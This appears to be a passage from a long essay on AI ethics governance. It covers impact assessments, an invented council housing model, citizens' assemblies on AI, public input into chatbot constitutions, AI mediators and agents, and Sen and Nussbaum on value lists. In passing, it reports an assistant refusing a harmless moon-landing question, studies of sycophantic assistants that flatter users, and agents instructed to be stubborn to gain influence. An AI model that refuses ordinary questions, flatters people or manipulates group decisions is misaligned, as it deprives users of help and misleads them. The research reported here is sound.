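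One question, probably the most important in the housing case, is whether the outcome that the model predicts has a "fair, reasonable, and widely acceptable definition". The team plans to label a site "suitable" if the council has already accepted it for housing, although the word sounds like a judgement about the land. It would train the model on these sites and an equal number of others labelled "unsuitable". Since officials have only ever considered proposed sites, some of the "unsuitable" examples may be good places that nobody had put forward. The model is supposed to find such places, but it could learn to reject them. Residents don't need to understand machine learning to object to this definition, but someone has to show it to them.

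A citizens' panel takes part in this first assessment. The council then restores the consultation with neighbours and limits the model to a small area. The team then builds the model and checks whether the result still matches what it assessed.

By then the team has also added commercial buildings to the model, because a new planning policy allows developers to turn them into housing. The model had been selecting too few sites, all with little green or public space. The team has therefore removed the information about green space, so a park or garden no longer counts against a site.

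In the written assessment, the team recognises that local business owners now have more at stake. The team does not mention the people who use the parks and gardens, and says only that it will monitor the effects closely. A citizens' jury takes part in this second assessment, but only after the team has changed the model.

A model can become wrong when the world changes, so after the launch the team repeats the assessment on dates it sets in advance, more often if the system could do more damage. Leslie and colleagues give an example from children's social care. Previous contact with social services predicts later abuse or neglect, partly because those services did not work very well in the past. If reforms make them effective, a model trained on the old data will mark families as dangerous because they received help.

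In the borough, the third round brings complaints. A developer has applied to build on Ali's garden. George, who runs a popular restaurant, says landlords are refusing to renew business leases because developers offer them more. Katherine, who is 73, finally has a home she can get around in, but the only leisure centre within two kilometres closed last year, and the model's data still included it. Terry says the plan is "kicking us out". The planning lead is pleased that his staff can review applications faster and still hear from residents.

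### Repairing or withdrawing the model

The team can now update the model or stop using it, and Leslie and colleagues describe what follows in each case. If the team updates it, the model gets current data and takes green space into account again. It selects fewer sites, but the borough still builds fast enough to meet its target, so the team may never have needed to remove the green-space information. Businesses continue to lose their premises, because the council will not let the model contradict its planning policy.

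If the team withdraws the model, the council consults residents on what share of new homes should be affordable, what "affordable" means, and which commercial buildings developers may convert. Construction slows to its earlier rate, and the council may miss its target. All three questions are about housing policy, and the council could have asked them before anyone built a model.

It isn't clear what would oblige a team to withdraw a system. Leslie and colleagues mention the option of stopping when a model performs too badly for retraining to help. That would not cover a model that accurately finds legal building sites but empties the high street. In the exercise, participants also consider social harms, but they decide by the group's overall view, and no level of harm requires them to stop. Residents can complain between assessments, but the template does not require the team to reopen an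 assessment in response. Residents also cannot suspend the system unless the team has chosen to give them that power.

### Six conditions and four maxims

Such a procedure depends on how its participants talk to each other. Leslie and colleagues set out six conditions for meaningful deliberation, drawing on philosophers such as Jürgen Habermas. The failures in this table are illustrative.

| Condition | What it requires | How it could fail in the borough |
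|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | People consider the interests of everyone affected equally | Planners count the gains to home buyers but not the higher rents for tenants like Terry |
| Non-coercion | Nobody uses pressure to restrict the exchange of reasons | A landlord hints to a restaurant owner that objecting could cost him his lease |
| Sincerity | People mean what they say | The council asks whether it should use the model after signing the contract for it |
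| Consistency and coherence | Arguments are clear and free of contradictions | An official calls the model's results mere advice, then says that staff may not depart from them |
| Mutual respect and egalitarian reciprocity | Everyone gets respect and an equal opportunity to contribute | The chair lets the data scientist finish but interrupts the 17-year-old gardener |
| Inclusiveness and publicity | Nobody affected who could add something is left out, and all relevant information gets a hearing | The team meets online only, and people in emergency accommodation cannot join |

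An observer could check some of these conditions by noting who came and how long each person spoke. Sincerity and impartiality are much harder to verify, since a skilled official can fake both. Impartiality is also harder for some people than for others. Ali comes to the meeting because he loves a particular garden, while a planner can seem impartial simply because they have nothing personal at risk.

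Leslie and colleagues believe that inclusive, open and impartial deliberation tends to produce sounder conclusions, and suggest that the success of modern science is "perhaps evidence enough". This is not a strong argument, because scientists can test their claims by experiment, while the borough can't determine that way how much a garden is worth. Science also succeeded for centuries while excluding most people.

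The workbook adds four maxims that the philosopher Paul Grice published in 1975. People in a conversation should say as much as the others need and no more (quantity), say what is true and supported by evidence (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner). Grice was mainly describing what listeners assume about speakers, and used the maxims to explain how people convey more than they literally say.

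That makes them useful for spotting statements that mislead without being false. Suppose an official tells residents that the model passed its tests. The residents will assume that the official has mentioned everything important, and may conclude that the model is good at finding places to live. But the tests measured how often the model agreed with labels the team had taken from past planning decisions. By leaving this out, the official has broken the maxim of quantity. The maxims are less helpful as rules for residents, because it is fairly easy to be brief and orderly about a test result but much harder when explaining what a neighbourhood would lose with its garden.

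### Who gets heard

The American political scientist Lynn Sanders made a broader version of this complaint in *Against Deliberation* (1997). She argued that deliberation favours people who can present calm, well-organised arguments, and that listeners take some people more seriously than others regardless of what they say. Both disadvantage people who already have less power, including women, ethnic minorities and the poor. In studies of American juries, men and people with higher-status jobs talked more and had more influence. Sanders wanted to make room for testimony, in which people describe their own experience without having to turn it into an argument about the common good.

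The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in the 1990s that the usual norms of deliberation favour assertive, formal and unemotional speech, which people learn at university and in professional jobs. She thought that greeting, rhetoric and storytelling were also legitimate ways to communicate in politics, and that a group which dismisses them can exclude people even when they are present.

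A team could miss the point of Terry's complaint because "kicking us out" is vague and emotional, and he offers no figures. An economist who warned the council of "displacement effects" would make much the same point but would probably get a more respectful hearing.

Later experiments support part of this objection and suggest a remedy. Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker (2012) asked groups of five people to agree on a fair way to distribute income. Women spoke much less than their equal share when they were in the minority and the group decided by majority vote. This gap disappeared when the group had to be unanimous, presumably because the men could no longer ignore them. Several of the Turing exercises end with a vote, so a trainer might consider a different rule.

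Leslie and colleagues accept much of the objection. They write that people often steer real discussions to protect dominant interests, and that unequal education undermines equal participation. They advise teams to examine differences in power between civil servants, experts, policymakers and citizens, and to offer training and technical resources to people who have lacked them. They also warn that a diverse team will not help much if its members from marginalised groups all hold junior posts.

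These measures would help, and so would paying participants and providing childcare. But they mostly help residents meet the existing standard, which Young wanted to change. A course in planning law might get Terry a better hearing, but offering him one treats the way he talks as the problem. The condition of mutual respect leaves room for stories and testimony, but they fit less easily with the advice to judge claims about values by their "inferential strengths and weaknesses."

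Testimony is not enough, however, because the council would still have to decide how much to build even if Terry and Hayley both described their lives movingly. A sensible compromise is to hear people's experience first, in whatever form they choose, and then argue about what to do. Confident and educated people would still have more influence without deliberation, because they also write better letters to the council and know more councillors.

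### Authority over the question

A fair discussion may still come too late. In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of citizen participation on a "ladder". She classed informing and consulting people as tokenism, because nobody has to act on what the citizens say. Partnership was the lowest rung that gave citizens real power. By that standard, two of the four Turing objectives are token. This seems too harsh for low-stakes projects, since few residents would want a partnership over software that schedules repairs to the council's own vans, but her concern is reasonable for the housing model.

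The council suggests the model before the team has spoken to any residents. The team asks whether AI is the right solution, but by then it has a proposal to defend. The workshop's vote cannot stop the project, so residents can influence the modifications but cannot choose an alternative, such as hiring more planning officers.

*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) distinguishes outcome pluralism from procedural pluralism. Outcome pluralism means that a system's outputs reflect different values or groups. Procedural pluralism means that the people affected have authority over how the project defines the problem, which categories and evidence it uses, how it combines conflicting judgements, and how they can appeal. A system can have outcome pluralism without procedural pluralism. For example, the housing model could recommend sites that please tenants, shopkeepers and environmentalists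 even if none of them had any say in what "suitable" meant.

A project in Montréal shows how hard it is to share this authority completely. Mushkani and colleagues worked with 30 community organisations on a program that generates pictures of public spaces. Participants suggested 634 ideas about what makes such a space inclusive and helped reduce them to six criteria, including safety and comfort. They then compared thousands of pairs of pictures, judging up to three criteria at a time. But the training method required a single winner for each pair. If one picture seemed safer and the other looked more comfortable and inviting, the second won because it did better on more criteria, and the training data didn't record the conflict.

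*The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis (Mushkani, 2026), reports that residents preferred the retrained program's pictures to the original's in 700 of 2,100 comparisons, preferred the original's in 300, and were neutral in 1,100. Those who were neutral may have been tired, seen little difference, or thought that each picture had its merits. The participants had real authority over the criteria, which is more than most projects offer, but they had less authority over the rule that combined their answers.

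In the housing case, the best time to argue about what counts as "suitable" is before the team trains the model. Leslie and colleagues note that changing the definition after launch would be difficult because it would require extensive consultation and the council's approval. A resident who first hears about the model from a map of approved sites has probably missed the easiest chance to change it.

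The thesis proposes that cities keep a disagreement log, a structured record of where people disagree, their reasons, the criteria involved and the consequences for the decision. Mushkani would link each record to a particular decision, an office that must answer for it, a trigger for review and a remedy. The borough's log might record that the gardeners oppose removing the green-space information because the model could then select their garden. It would list the head of planning as responsible and any developer's application to build on a green site as the trigger for an immediate review. When the application for Ali's garden came in, the council would have to reopen the question instead of waiting for the next scheduled assessment.

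The Turing template has teams write down concerns and how they will address them, and check that a chain of people remains responsible for the system. But it has no separate place for objections the team rejected, and it gives objectors no right to a reply. A log would add both. Its value would depend on who wrote it, because a team could summarise the gardeners' objection as "some concern about amenities". Letting objectors approve the wording would be an easy precaution.

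Mushkani also wants a standing panel of 12 to 18 residents, most of them chosen by a stratified lottery, to meet about four times a year and review the log. The panel could block a badly framed project before the design stage, but could only recommend suspending a system already in use. A city office would need the power to act on that recommendation, and residents could appeal to an independent body. All this costs money, and Mushkani suggests lighter requirements for low-impact systems. Mushkani also warns of hollow implementation, in which a city completes every document but changes nothing.

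### Assessments in law

A legal duty might make an assessment harder to ignore. The Council of Europe, which drew up the AI convention, has published HUDERIA, a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Alan Turing Institute prepared the original proposal, and the two procedures are closely related. HUDERIA also includes stakeholder engagement, along with an analysis of the system's context, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan to reduce them.

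Despite its origins, HUDERIA is not mandatory, and the Council of Europe states that it is not an aid to interpreting the convention either. Governments that join the convention must manage the risks of AI, but they can use HUDERIA, adapt it or choose another method. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page, ministers approved the general methodology on 26 February 2025 and, a year later, a more detailed set of resources for analysing a system's context.

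Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires some organizations to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI system. It covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what could go wrong, who will supervise it, and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must also send the results to a regulator and update the assessment if any of these facts change.

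The Digital Omnibus amendment, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the start of this duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, along with other duties for high-risk systems in areas such as public services and employment. Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

The European assessment is stronger than the Turing one in that an outside authority receives the results, though the public body doesn't need that authority's approval to proceed. It is weaker on deliberation because the Act encourages organisations to involve affected people but does not require it, so officials could complete the assessment alone. The European assessment also covers fewer systems. Even if the borough were in the EU, the duty probably wouldn't apply to its model, because the model classifies land and the Act's list for public services concerns systems that assess people.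 The duty would much more clearly apply to a program that decided who qualified for housing benefit.

There is little evidence so far that these procedures improve decisions. Leslie and colleagues tested their exercises but give no example of a real project that an assessment changed or stopped. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Introduces HUDERIA for AI Risk and Impact Assessments* mentions pilots in Norway and Spain but gives no results. No city has yet taken Mushkani's proposals through a full cycle, from buying a system to retiring it. The European duty has not yet taken effect. As a simple test, teams could write down what they intend to build before they meet any residents, and someone outside the team could compare that plan with what they build.

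## What trials of public deliberation on AI have found

Since 2019, researchers, companies and public bodies have also run trials, separate from individual AI projects, in which ordinary people weighed values about AI. The earliest brought a few dozen people together in person for several days, and some of the latest used AI agents to argue on people's behalf.

Organisers use the word "deliberation" for several activities. Some organisers only collect opinions and then decide for themselves what to make of them. Others aggregate opinions into one result using a rule, such as a majority vote. People deliberate only if they also exchange reasons. In the invented borough, a questionnaire about green space would collect opinions and a referendum on a garden would aggregate them. A citizens' jury would deliberate, though it might still vote at the end.

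The difference matters because people who never hear each other's reasons have little cause to change their minds. It also matters what people still disagreed about, how minorities fared, and whether anyone had to act on the result, but few of the trials provide evidence on all of this.

### Two juries on accuracy and explanation

In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report on two citizens' juries they organised in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019 to find out whether people think AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. They advertised for jurors, mainly on a job website, and chose 18 for each city from 451 applicants. The jurors roughly matched the population of England in age, gender, ethnicity and education, and in how comfortable they were with automated decisions.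 Each received £500 for five days of hearing and questioning witnesses and discussing the evidence.

The jurors considered three imaginary AI systems in four settings, and voted secretly after discussing each one:

| System | Diagnosing strokes | Matching donor kidneys | Shortlisting job applicants | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation, less accurate than an expert | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
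| Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| No explanation, more accurate than an expert | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

One juror compared a transplant to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". Jurors thought a rejected job applicant, by contrast, could use an explanation to do better next time. They also suspected that data about jobs and crime were more likely to be biased, and that an explanation would make a biased decision easier to challenge.

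The same 36 people ranked accuracy and explanation differently depending on the setting, which is good evidence against a fixed ranking of the two, though not against a list of values that includes both. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that people might not want a law entitling everyone to an explanation in all circumstances.

The choice of witnesses may explain part of the difference. On health, the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. On the other two subjects, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, but not from a job applicant or a defendant. The juries also disagreed about recruitment. Manchester's votes split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose the middle one. Both juries had the same evidence and facilitators, so one jury's result may not be repeated by another of this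 size.

Because the jurors voted only after their discussions, the figures do not show whether anyone changed their mind. Disagreement remained, and in criminal justice no system won a majority. Jurors in the minority could record their reasons with their votes, but had no other protection. The result was not binding, but the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator that had helped pay for the juries, drew on them for guidance it wrote with the Turing Institute. The guidance advises organisations to consider the context when deciding how to explain AI decisions.

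### Assemblies in 2025 and 2026

A mini-public is a small group of citizens, usually drawn by lottery, who hear evidence and deliberate. Most recent mini-publics on AI have had a broader task than the British juries. The Irish Times reported in *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) that an Irish jury of 24 people considered AI in healthcare between September and December 2024 and called for strong legislation. The jury was not choosing between accuracy and explanation, so its answer does not contradict the British one.

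EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes in detail an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland that met for four days in November 2025. The organisers, at a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 random addresses. Only 734 people answered the accompanying survey, and 177 of them were willing and able to attend. The organisers chose 40 of those 177 by a lottery weighted by age, sex, education and political views.

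University graduates made up 44% of those who answered the survey and 49% of the volunteers, but the weighting helped bring their share down to 37.5% of the final group. People on the political right were less likely to volunteer, and the lottery only partly corrected this. It could not correct for the nine in ten people who never replied, some of whom may have felt they knew too little about AI.

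The participants chose the issues themselves, so they had more control over the question than the British jurors had. They agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, labels for work created by humans, and support for people whose jobs change. Their shared message was that AI should serve human beings, which would be hard for anyone to reject, and that it should not make decisions in their place. The organisers' findings come from the survey beforehand and from the deliberations, so they do not show how much the 40 people's views changed or what happened to minority opinions. The proposals are not legally binding, and the participants offered them "in the hope that they will be well received".

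Companies have held larger events. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes one in November 2025 with 503 people from India and the United States. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran it with Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and the AI company Cohere. Two earlier forums brought together 1,500 people from six countries. Participants were open to various chatbot uses as long as they were properly informed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Let the public govern AI*. In 2025 the companies asked how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Both questions assume agents will exist, and Meta describes the answers as feedback, which companies are free to ignore.

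National governments have been slower. An Irish parliamentary committee called for a citizens' assembly on AI in December 2025, RTÉ reported, and was still calling for one in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Scotland, 99 people spent a day in spring 2026 discussing AI and data at a stakeholder assembly, which brings together people with an interest in the subject instead of a cross-section of the public. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* summarises the participants' recommendations to the Scottish and UK governments.

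### Public input on how chatbots behave

A company that trains a chatbot can act on public opinion more directly than a government can, because it can change the rules the chatbot learns. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge its own answers. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the American public to write one.

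The researchers recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because such people had given unusable answers in a pilot. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote for or against short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse.

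The software sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated probabilities that a member of each group would agree with it:

group-aware consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement. The larger group had nearly twice as many members, so about three quarters of all participants would support the statement. But its score would be 0.95 × 0.4, or 0.38, far below the cut-off of about 0.72.

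*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right. The smaller group can in effect veto a principle it dislikes, but it cannot obtain one that matters only to its own members. A minority too small or scattered for the software to identify as a group has no veto.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did equally well at language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why the evidence shows it wasn't, while the other model refused to answer.

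In this trial, Polis mostly aggregated opinions, although Huang and colleagues call it a platform for online deliberation. Participants could read and vote on other people's statements but not discuss them, and nobody measured whether their views changed. Because participants voted on each principle separately, they never had to decide which of two conflicting principles should take priority. The researchers left those conflicts to the model, and they accept that such choices need much more human input. A follow-up, *C3AI* (2025), noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows each principle.

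The public's constitution determined how the researchers trained the experimental model, which gave the participants more influence than most assemblies have. Anthropic was not bound to apply it to its products, but in 2024 the company added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI used a looser procedure for its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts and explained their choices, but did not review the Model Spec. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. An AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content,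 sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure may overstate how well the document matches people's views. OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which may partly explain why its rankings matched people's. The participants also judged answers in isolation, so they could say whether a chatbot should write erotica, for example, without considering how to protect children.

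Researchers and AI models turned the answers into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company did not check the final proposals with the participants. It focused on preferences that many participants shared and left their disagreements for future research, so minority views had little chance of changing anything. The exercise collected opinions and may well have shown OpenAI where its rules surprise people, but the participants had no say in how the company responded.

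### An AI mediator

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that researchers at Google DeepMind built to bring people closer to deliberation without gathering them in person. The system drafts a joint statement for a small group, usually of five people. The researchers named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose work also informs the Turing Institute's conditions for deliberation.

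Each participant privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many group statements, and a second model predicts how each participant would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in an election and shows the group the top drafts. The participants rank these and write criticisms of the winner, and the system produces revised statements in the same way. Participants never speak to one another, but they respond to a text that draws on other people's reasons, so the process is an indirect form of deliberation that includes a lot of aggregation.

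More than 5,700 UK residents took part in the experiments, which dealt with British politics rather than AI. Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were other participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, so professionals might have done better.

After the discussions, the larger side's lead over the smaller side within a group had grown by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that was unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read and rated each other's opinions, with no mediator, did not converge.

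The researchers also recruited 200 people, representative of the UK population, for three online sessions in 2023. Support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. The sessions had no effect on policy, and participants had not been promised any.

Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average. An analysis of the wording gave their opinions a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones. This extra influence on the text did not make the minority position more popular. The majority side gained supporters in 29 to 32% of the discussions, compared with 20 to 26% for the minority side. That difference may be fair, since a majority may have better arguments.

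### AI agents in place of participants

An AI mediator saves time for organisers but not for participants, who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the remaining limit and explores giving each person an AI representative, which could in principle let them take part in hundreds of discussions.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested the idea by asking 746 Americans to help divide a budget among four priorities for AI safety. The priorities on privacy, for instance, included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Each person tried three procedures. In one, they debated with four AI agents that played other citizens. In another, an agent interviewed them and then debated for them. In the third, a single AI model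 interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

Participants rated their satisfaction with the direct debate at an average of 7.6 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for the debate by agents and 6.1 for the single model. They considered the two debates about equally fair. Their preferred budgets changed after every procedure, by 15.4 percentage points after debating directly and 13.9 after sending an agent. No participant debated with another human, so the trial does not compare agents with a citizens' jury. When the researchers asked participants to imagine that comparison, opinions split evenly.

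An agent's influence depended on its instructions and its underlying model. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 more debates with simulated people and scored how closely the final budget matched what each person wanted. The score is 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the two in percentage points, so someone who wanted to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent but got four equal shares would score 80. Agents did better for their owners when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, named exact figures or spoke later. Agents running on Claude gained more influence than those running on other models, and agents running on Mistral gained less.

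Confident talkers also have an advantage in human meetings, but with agents, anyone who knows that stubbornness helps can instruct an agent to be stubborn. Four in five participants were at least moderately worried about such manipulation. However, agents that told personal stories did about as well as agents that argued logically. Young's complaint that deliberation favours formal argument may therefore apply less to agents than to people.

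*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They might have felt differently if they had seen what such a system produces. Still, a procedure that sceptics avoid will under-represent them, which is a particular problem when the subject is AI.

### How well language models deliberate

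An agent that represents someone must judge what that person would accept after hearing the other side, not just repeat their opinion. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) examines whether language models can reason together about questions that have no verifiable answer. It uses 1,980 runs with groups of five AI agents on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed, such as climate policy and healthcare.

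Flechtner used the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for human groups. Participants rate a set of considerations and rank some policies, before and after the discussion. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate how similar their considerations are and how similar their policy rankings are, both on a scale from −1 to 1. The gap is the difference between the two figures:

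index = 1 − 2 × average gap

If two residents' considerations have a similarity of 0.8 and their policy rankings have a similarity of 0.7, the gap is 0.1 and the index is 0.8. If the similarity of their rankings is only 0.2, the gap is 0.6 and the index falls to −0.2. Two people who care about opposite things and want opposite policies can still score highly, because each can see why the other disagrees.

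The models were polite and gave reasons about as well as people do, scoring 2.94 out of 4 for discussion quality compared with 2.98 for a human event. But when they were given detailed instructions on how to deliberate, their index rose by only 0.029, compared with 0.099 in the human assemblies. They did best on a local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Their index fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala.

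The initial differences between the agents were also only about a third as large as those between human participants, probably because the models had learned from similar data. Human groups became less diverse as they talked, while the agents became slightly more diverse. In a pilot of 60 runs, Flechtner gave agents the values of real assembly members, which made them more diverse than the humans but did not improve their index. The humans had mainly moved closer in their policy preferences, while the agents moved closer in their considerations and kept the same preferences.

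The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, which had only two rounds of messages. They also date from late 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones. However, Flechtner cites a separate study of 54 models in which newer models and those built for reasoning were not consistently better at matching human deliberative reasoning. Progress in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, is a weak guide to this ability. Flechtner concludes that language models can help people deliberate but should not yet deliberate for them.

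### Whether mediation smooths over conflict

Flechtner also has doubts about the Habermas Machine, although its participants are human. When people rank a statement highly, they show that they find it acceptable. They may have reasoned their way to common ground, or the machine may have produced wording vague enough for everyone to accept. Flechtner thinks the original result fits both explanations, but does not call it wrong.

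*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) makes a broader complaint about AI assistants. Developers train assistants on people's preferences, and people like to hear that they are right, so an assistant may agree with a socialist in one conversation and a libertarian in the next. It reflects a wide range of values across its users without challenging any of them. Vishwarupe and colleagues want assistants to point out conflicts between values and to change position only when someone offers a reason.

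Researchers who built AI mediators have partly answered this criticism. In their experiments, people's own positions shifted as well as their ratings of the text, and reading other opinions without a mediator did not have this effect. The revised statements gave minorities more than their proportional weight, so the AI was not simply restating the majority view. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) add that a group statement can record disagreement as well as agreement. They also concede that people who never meet have less chance to build trust, and that a system seeking approval from a very large group might produce short, bland statements.

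One proposal, which nobody has yet tested properly, is to divide 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. An AI system would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each group of ten tables, and finally for all of them. Residents could read the statements from every stage and see where their objection disappeared.

There is better evidence against the charge that the Habermas Machine ignores minorities than against the charge that it hides conflict. An early experiment by Anthis and colleagues gives some support to the second charge. Agents speaking for simulated people first wrote AI policies in ordinary prose, and every discussion ended at the earliest opportunity because the agents already agreed. They disagreed persistently only when they had to divide a fixed budget, so that more money for one priority meant less for another. Real people are probably harder to please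 than these agents, but the Habermas Machine's participants also approved prose and did not have to give anything up.

In the borough, Hayley, who needs a bigger flat, and Ali, who helps run the community garden, might both endorse the statement "We should build homes quickly while protecting the green spaces residents value", but it would not tell the council what to do about Ali's garden. A mediator could instead write that the residents agree on converting empty offices and disagree about building on gardens. A planning officer could use that statement, though fewer people might give it the highest rating.

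## Whether a fair procedure can replace a list

A planning officer who knows exactly where residents disagree still needs a way to settle the disagreement. Leslie and colleagues recommend deliberation because they think no list of values has enough support to do this. The deliberation they recommend requires people to include everyone affected, say what they mean and treat one another as equals. These requirements are moral ones, so a critic could object that Leslie and colleagues still rely on a list of values and have only moved it into the rules for deliberation.

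### The values inside the procedure

Step by step, the objection is:

1. No list of values can be the common starting point for AI ethics, because thoughtful people disagree about values.
2. So people should settle conflicts between values by deliberation.
3. Deliberation settles a conflict properly only if it is inclusive, sincere and respectful.
4. Anyone who insists on these conditions relies on values, such as the equal standing of persons.
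5. Thoughtful people disagree about those values too.
6. So deliberation depends on a list with the same defect as the lists it was supposed to replace.

Someone could resist step 4 by treating the conditions as practical tools. An inclusive meeting collects more information, since residents know which streets flood. That is a good reason to invite them when the question is factual, but no test can show how much a garden is worth. Anyone who says inclusive meetings reach better answers to questions of value needs some view of what makes an answer better.

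Step 5 is also hard to deny. Some people think that elders, clergy or trained officials should decide such matters, and that a 17-year-old gardener should not have an equal say. Others accept all the conditions but consider them less urgent than getting families out of hostels. This is awkward for Leslie and colleagues in the housing case, because their value Connect closely matches their conditions for deliberation and is also one side of the dispute. An official who thinks that homes matter more than talking to the neighbours has to defend that opinion in a long discussion with them. The official may win, but by then the team will already have acted on the disputed value.

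The conclusion is less secure because it depends on the two kinds of list being equally controversial. More people probably accept that both sides should get a hearing than accept any particular ranking of privacy and safety. Still, a procedure without values is hard to find. Even a coin toss gives each side an equal chance, which is a kind of fairness, and leaving the decision to a minister relies on the assumption that ministers have the authority to make it. The objection therefore refutes the claim that deliberation is neutral, but procedural values might still be a better starting point than others, depending largely on what happens when a fair discussion ends badly.

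### An agreement that burdens a few people

Suppose the borough wants an AI voice assistant to answer its emergency housing line. Callers wait forty minutes, and some give up. The assistant would answer at once and find most families a room the same night. But the version the council can afford cannot recognise the speech of about one caller in 200, mostly people who stammer or have had a stroke, and it cuts them off. Keeping a few human operators for these callers would cost as much as ten rooms of emergency housing.

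A panel of 24 residents, two of whom stammer, considers the plan over three weekends. Nobody lies, bullies or interrupts. The panel votes 22 to 2 to dismiss the operators.

The two who lost the vote cannot complain about how the others treated them in the meeting, but they seem to have a serious complaint about the result. In a second version of the story, they vote for the plan too, because people have hung up on them all their lives and they no longer expect anything better. The decision is now unanimous, but it leaves the same callers without help.

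### Sen's refusal and Nussbaum's list

The fullest debate about whether to have a list concerns capabilities. Amartya Sen proposed in 1979 that we judge how well people live by what they are really able to do and be, such as whether they can eat well, move around or take part in their community. Income is a poor guide to this, since a person in a wheelchair may need more money than others to get around equally well. But the proposal does not settle which capabilities matter most.

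Sen declined to settle on a list himself. The abstract of *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (Sen, 2004) compares a "fixed and final" list for every purpose to a mausoleum. *Human Rights and Capabilities* (Sen, 2005) gives his two main reasons. People cannot choose the items and their weights sensibly without knowing what the list is for, and a list that comes entirely from theory leaves the public no say in what it includes. Sen often gives examples of important capabilities, and he objects only to a list that nobody could add to and that would not respond to public discussion. Leslie and colleagues hold much the same view of AI values, but Sen argues for it more fully.

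The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum shares Sen's approach but thinks it needs a list. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, she sets out ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, practical reason, play and control over one's environment. She argues that to be fully just, a society must guarantee all ten to every citizen, at least up to some threshold. Praising freedom in general cannot replace such a list, she argues, because freedoms conflict. For example, a factory's freedom to pollute reduces other people's freedom to enjoy clean air. Sen replied that freedom is good in itself but that people can misuse it, as men can misuse their strength. Nussbaum finds this absurd when applied to an employer's freedom to discriminate, which she considers unjust by definition.

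Nussbaum also doubts that public discussion alone will protect people who have learned to expect little. Women who have always heard that school is for boys may not ask to go. Sen recognises this problem of "adaptive preferences", and Nussbaum argues that he therefore needs some standard besides what people currently want. She treats the central capabilities as limits on how a government may pursue other goals, so it may not take away someone's freedom of religion to make the country richer. Her model is a doctrine of India's Supreme Court that protects essential features of the constitution even from amendment, since without such limits a large enough majority could vote any protection away.

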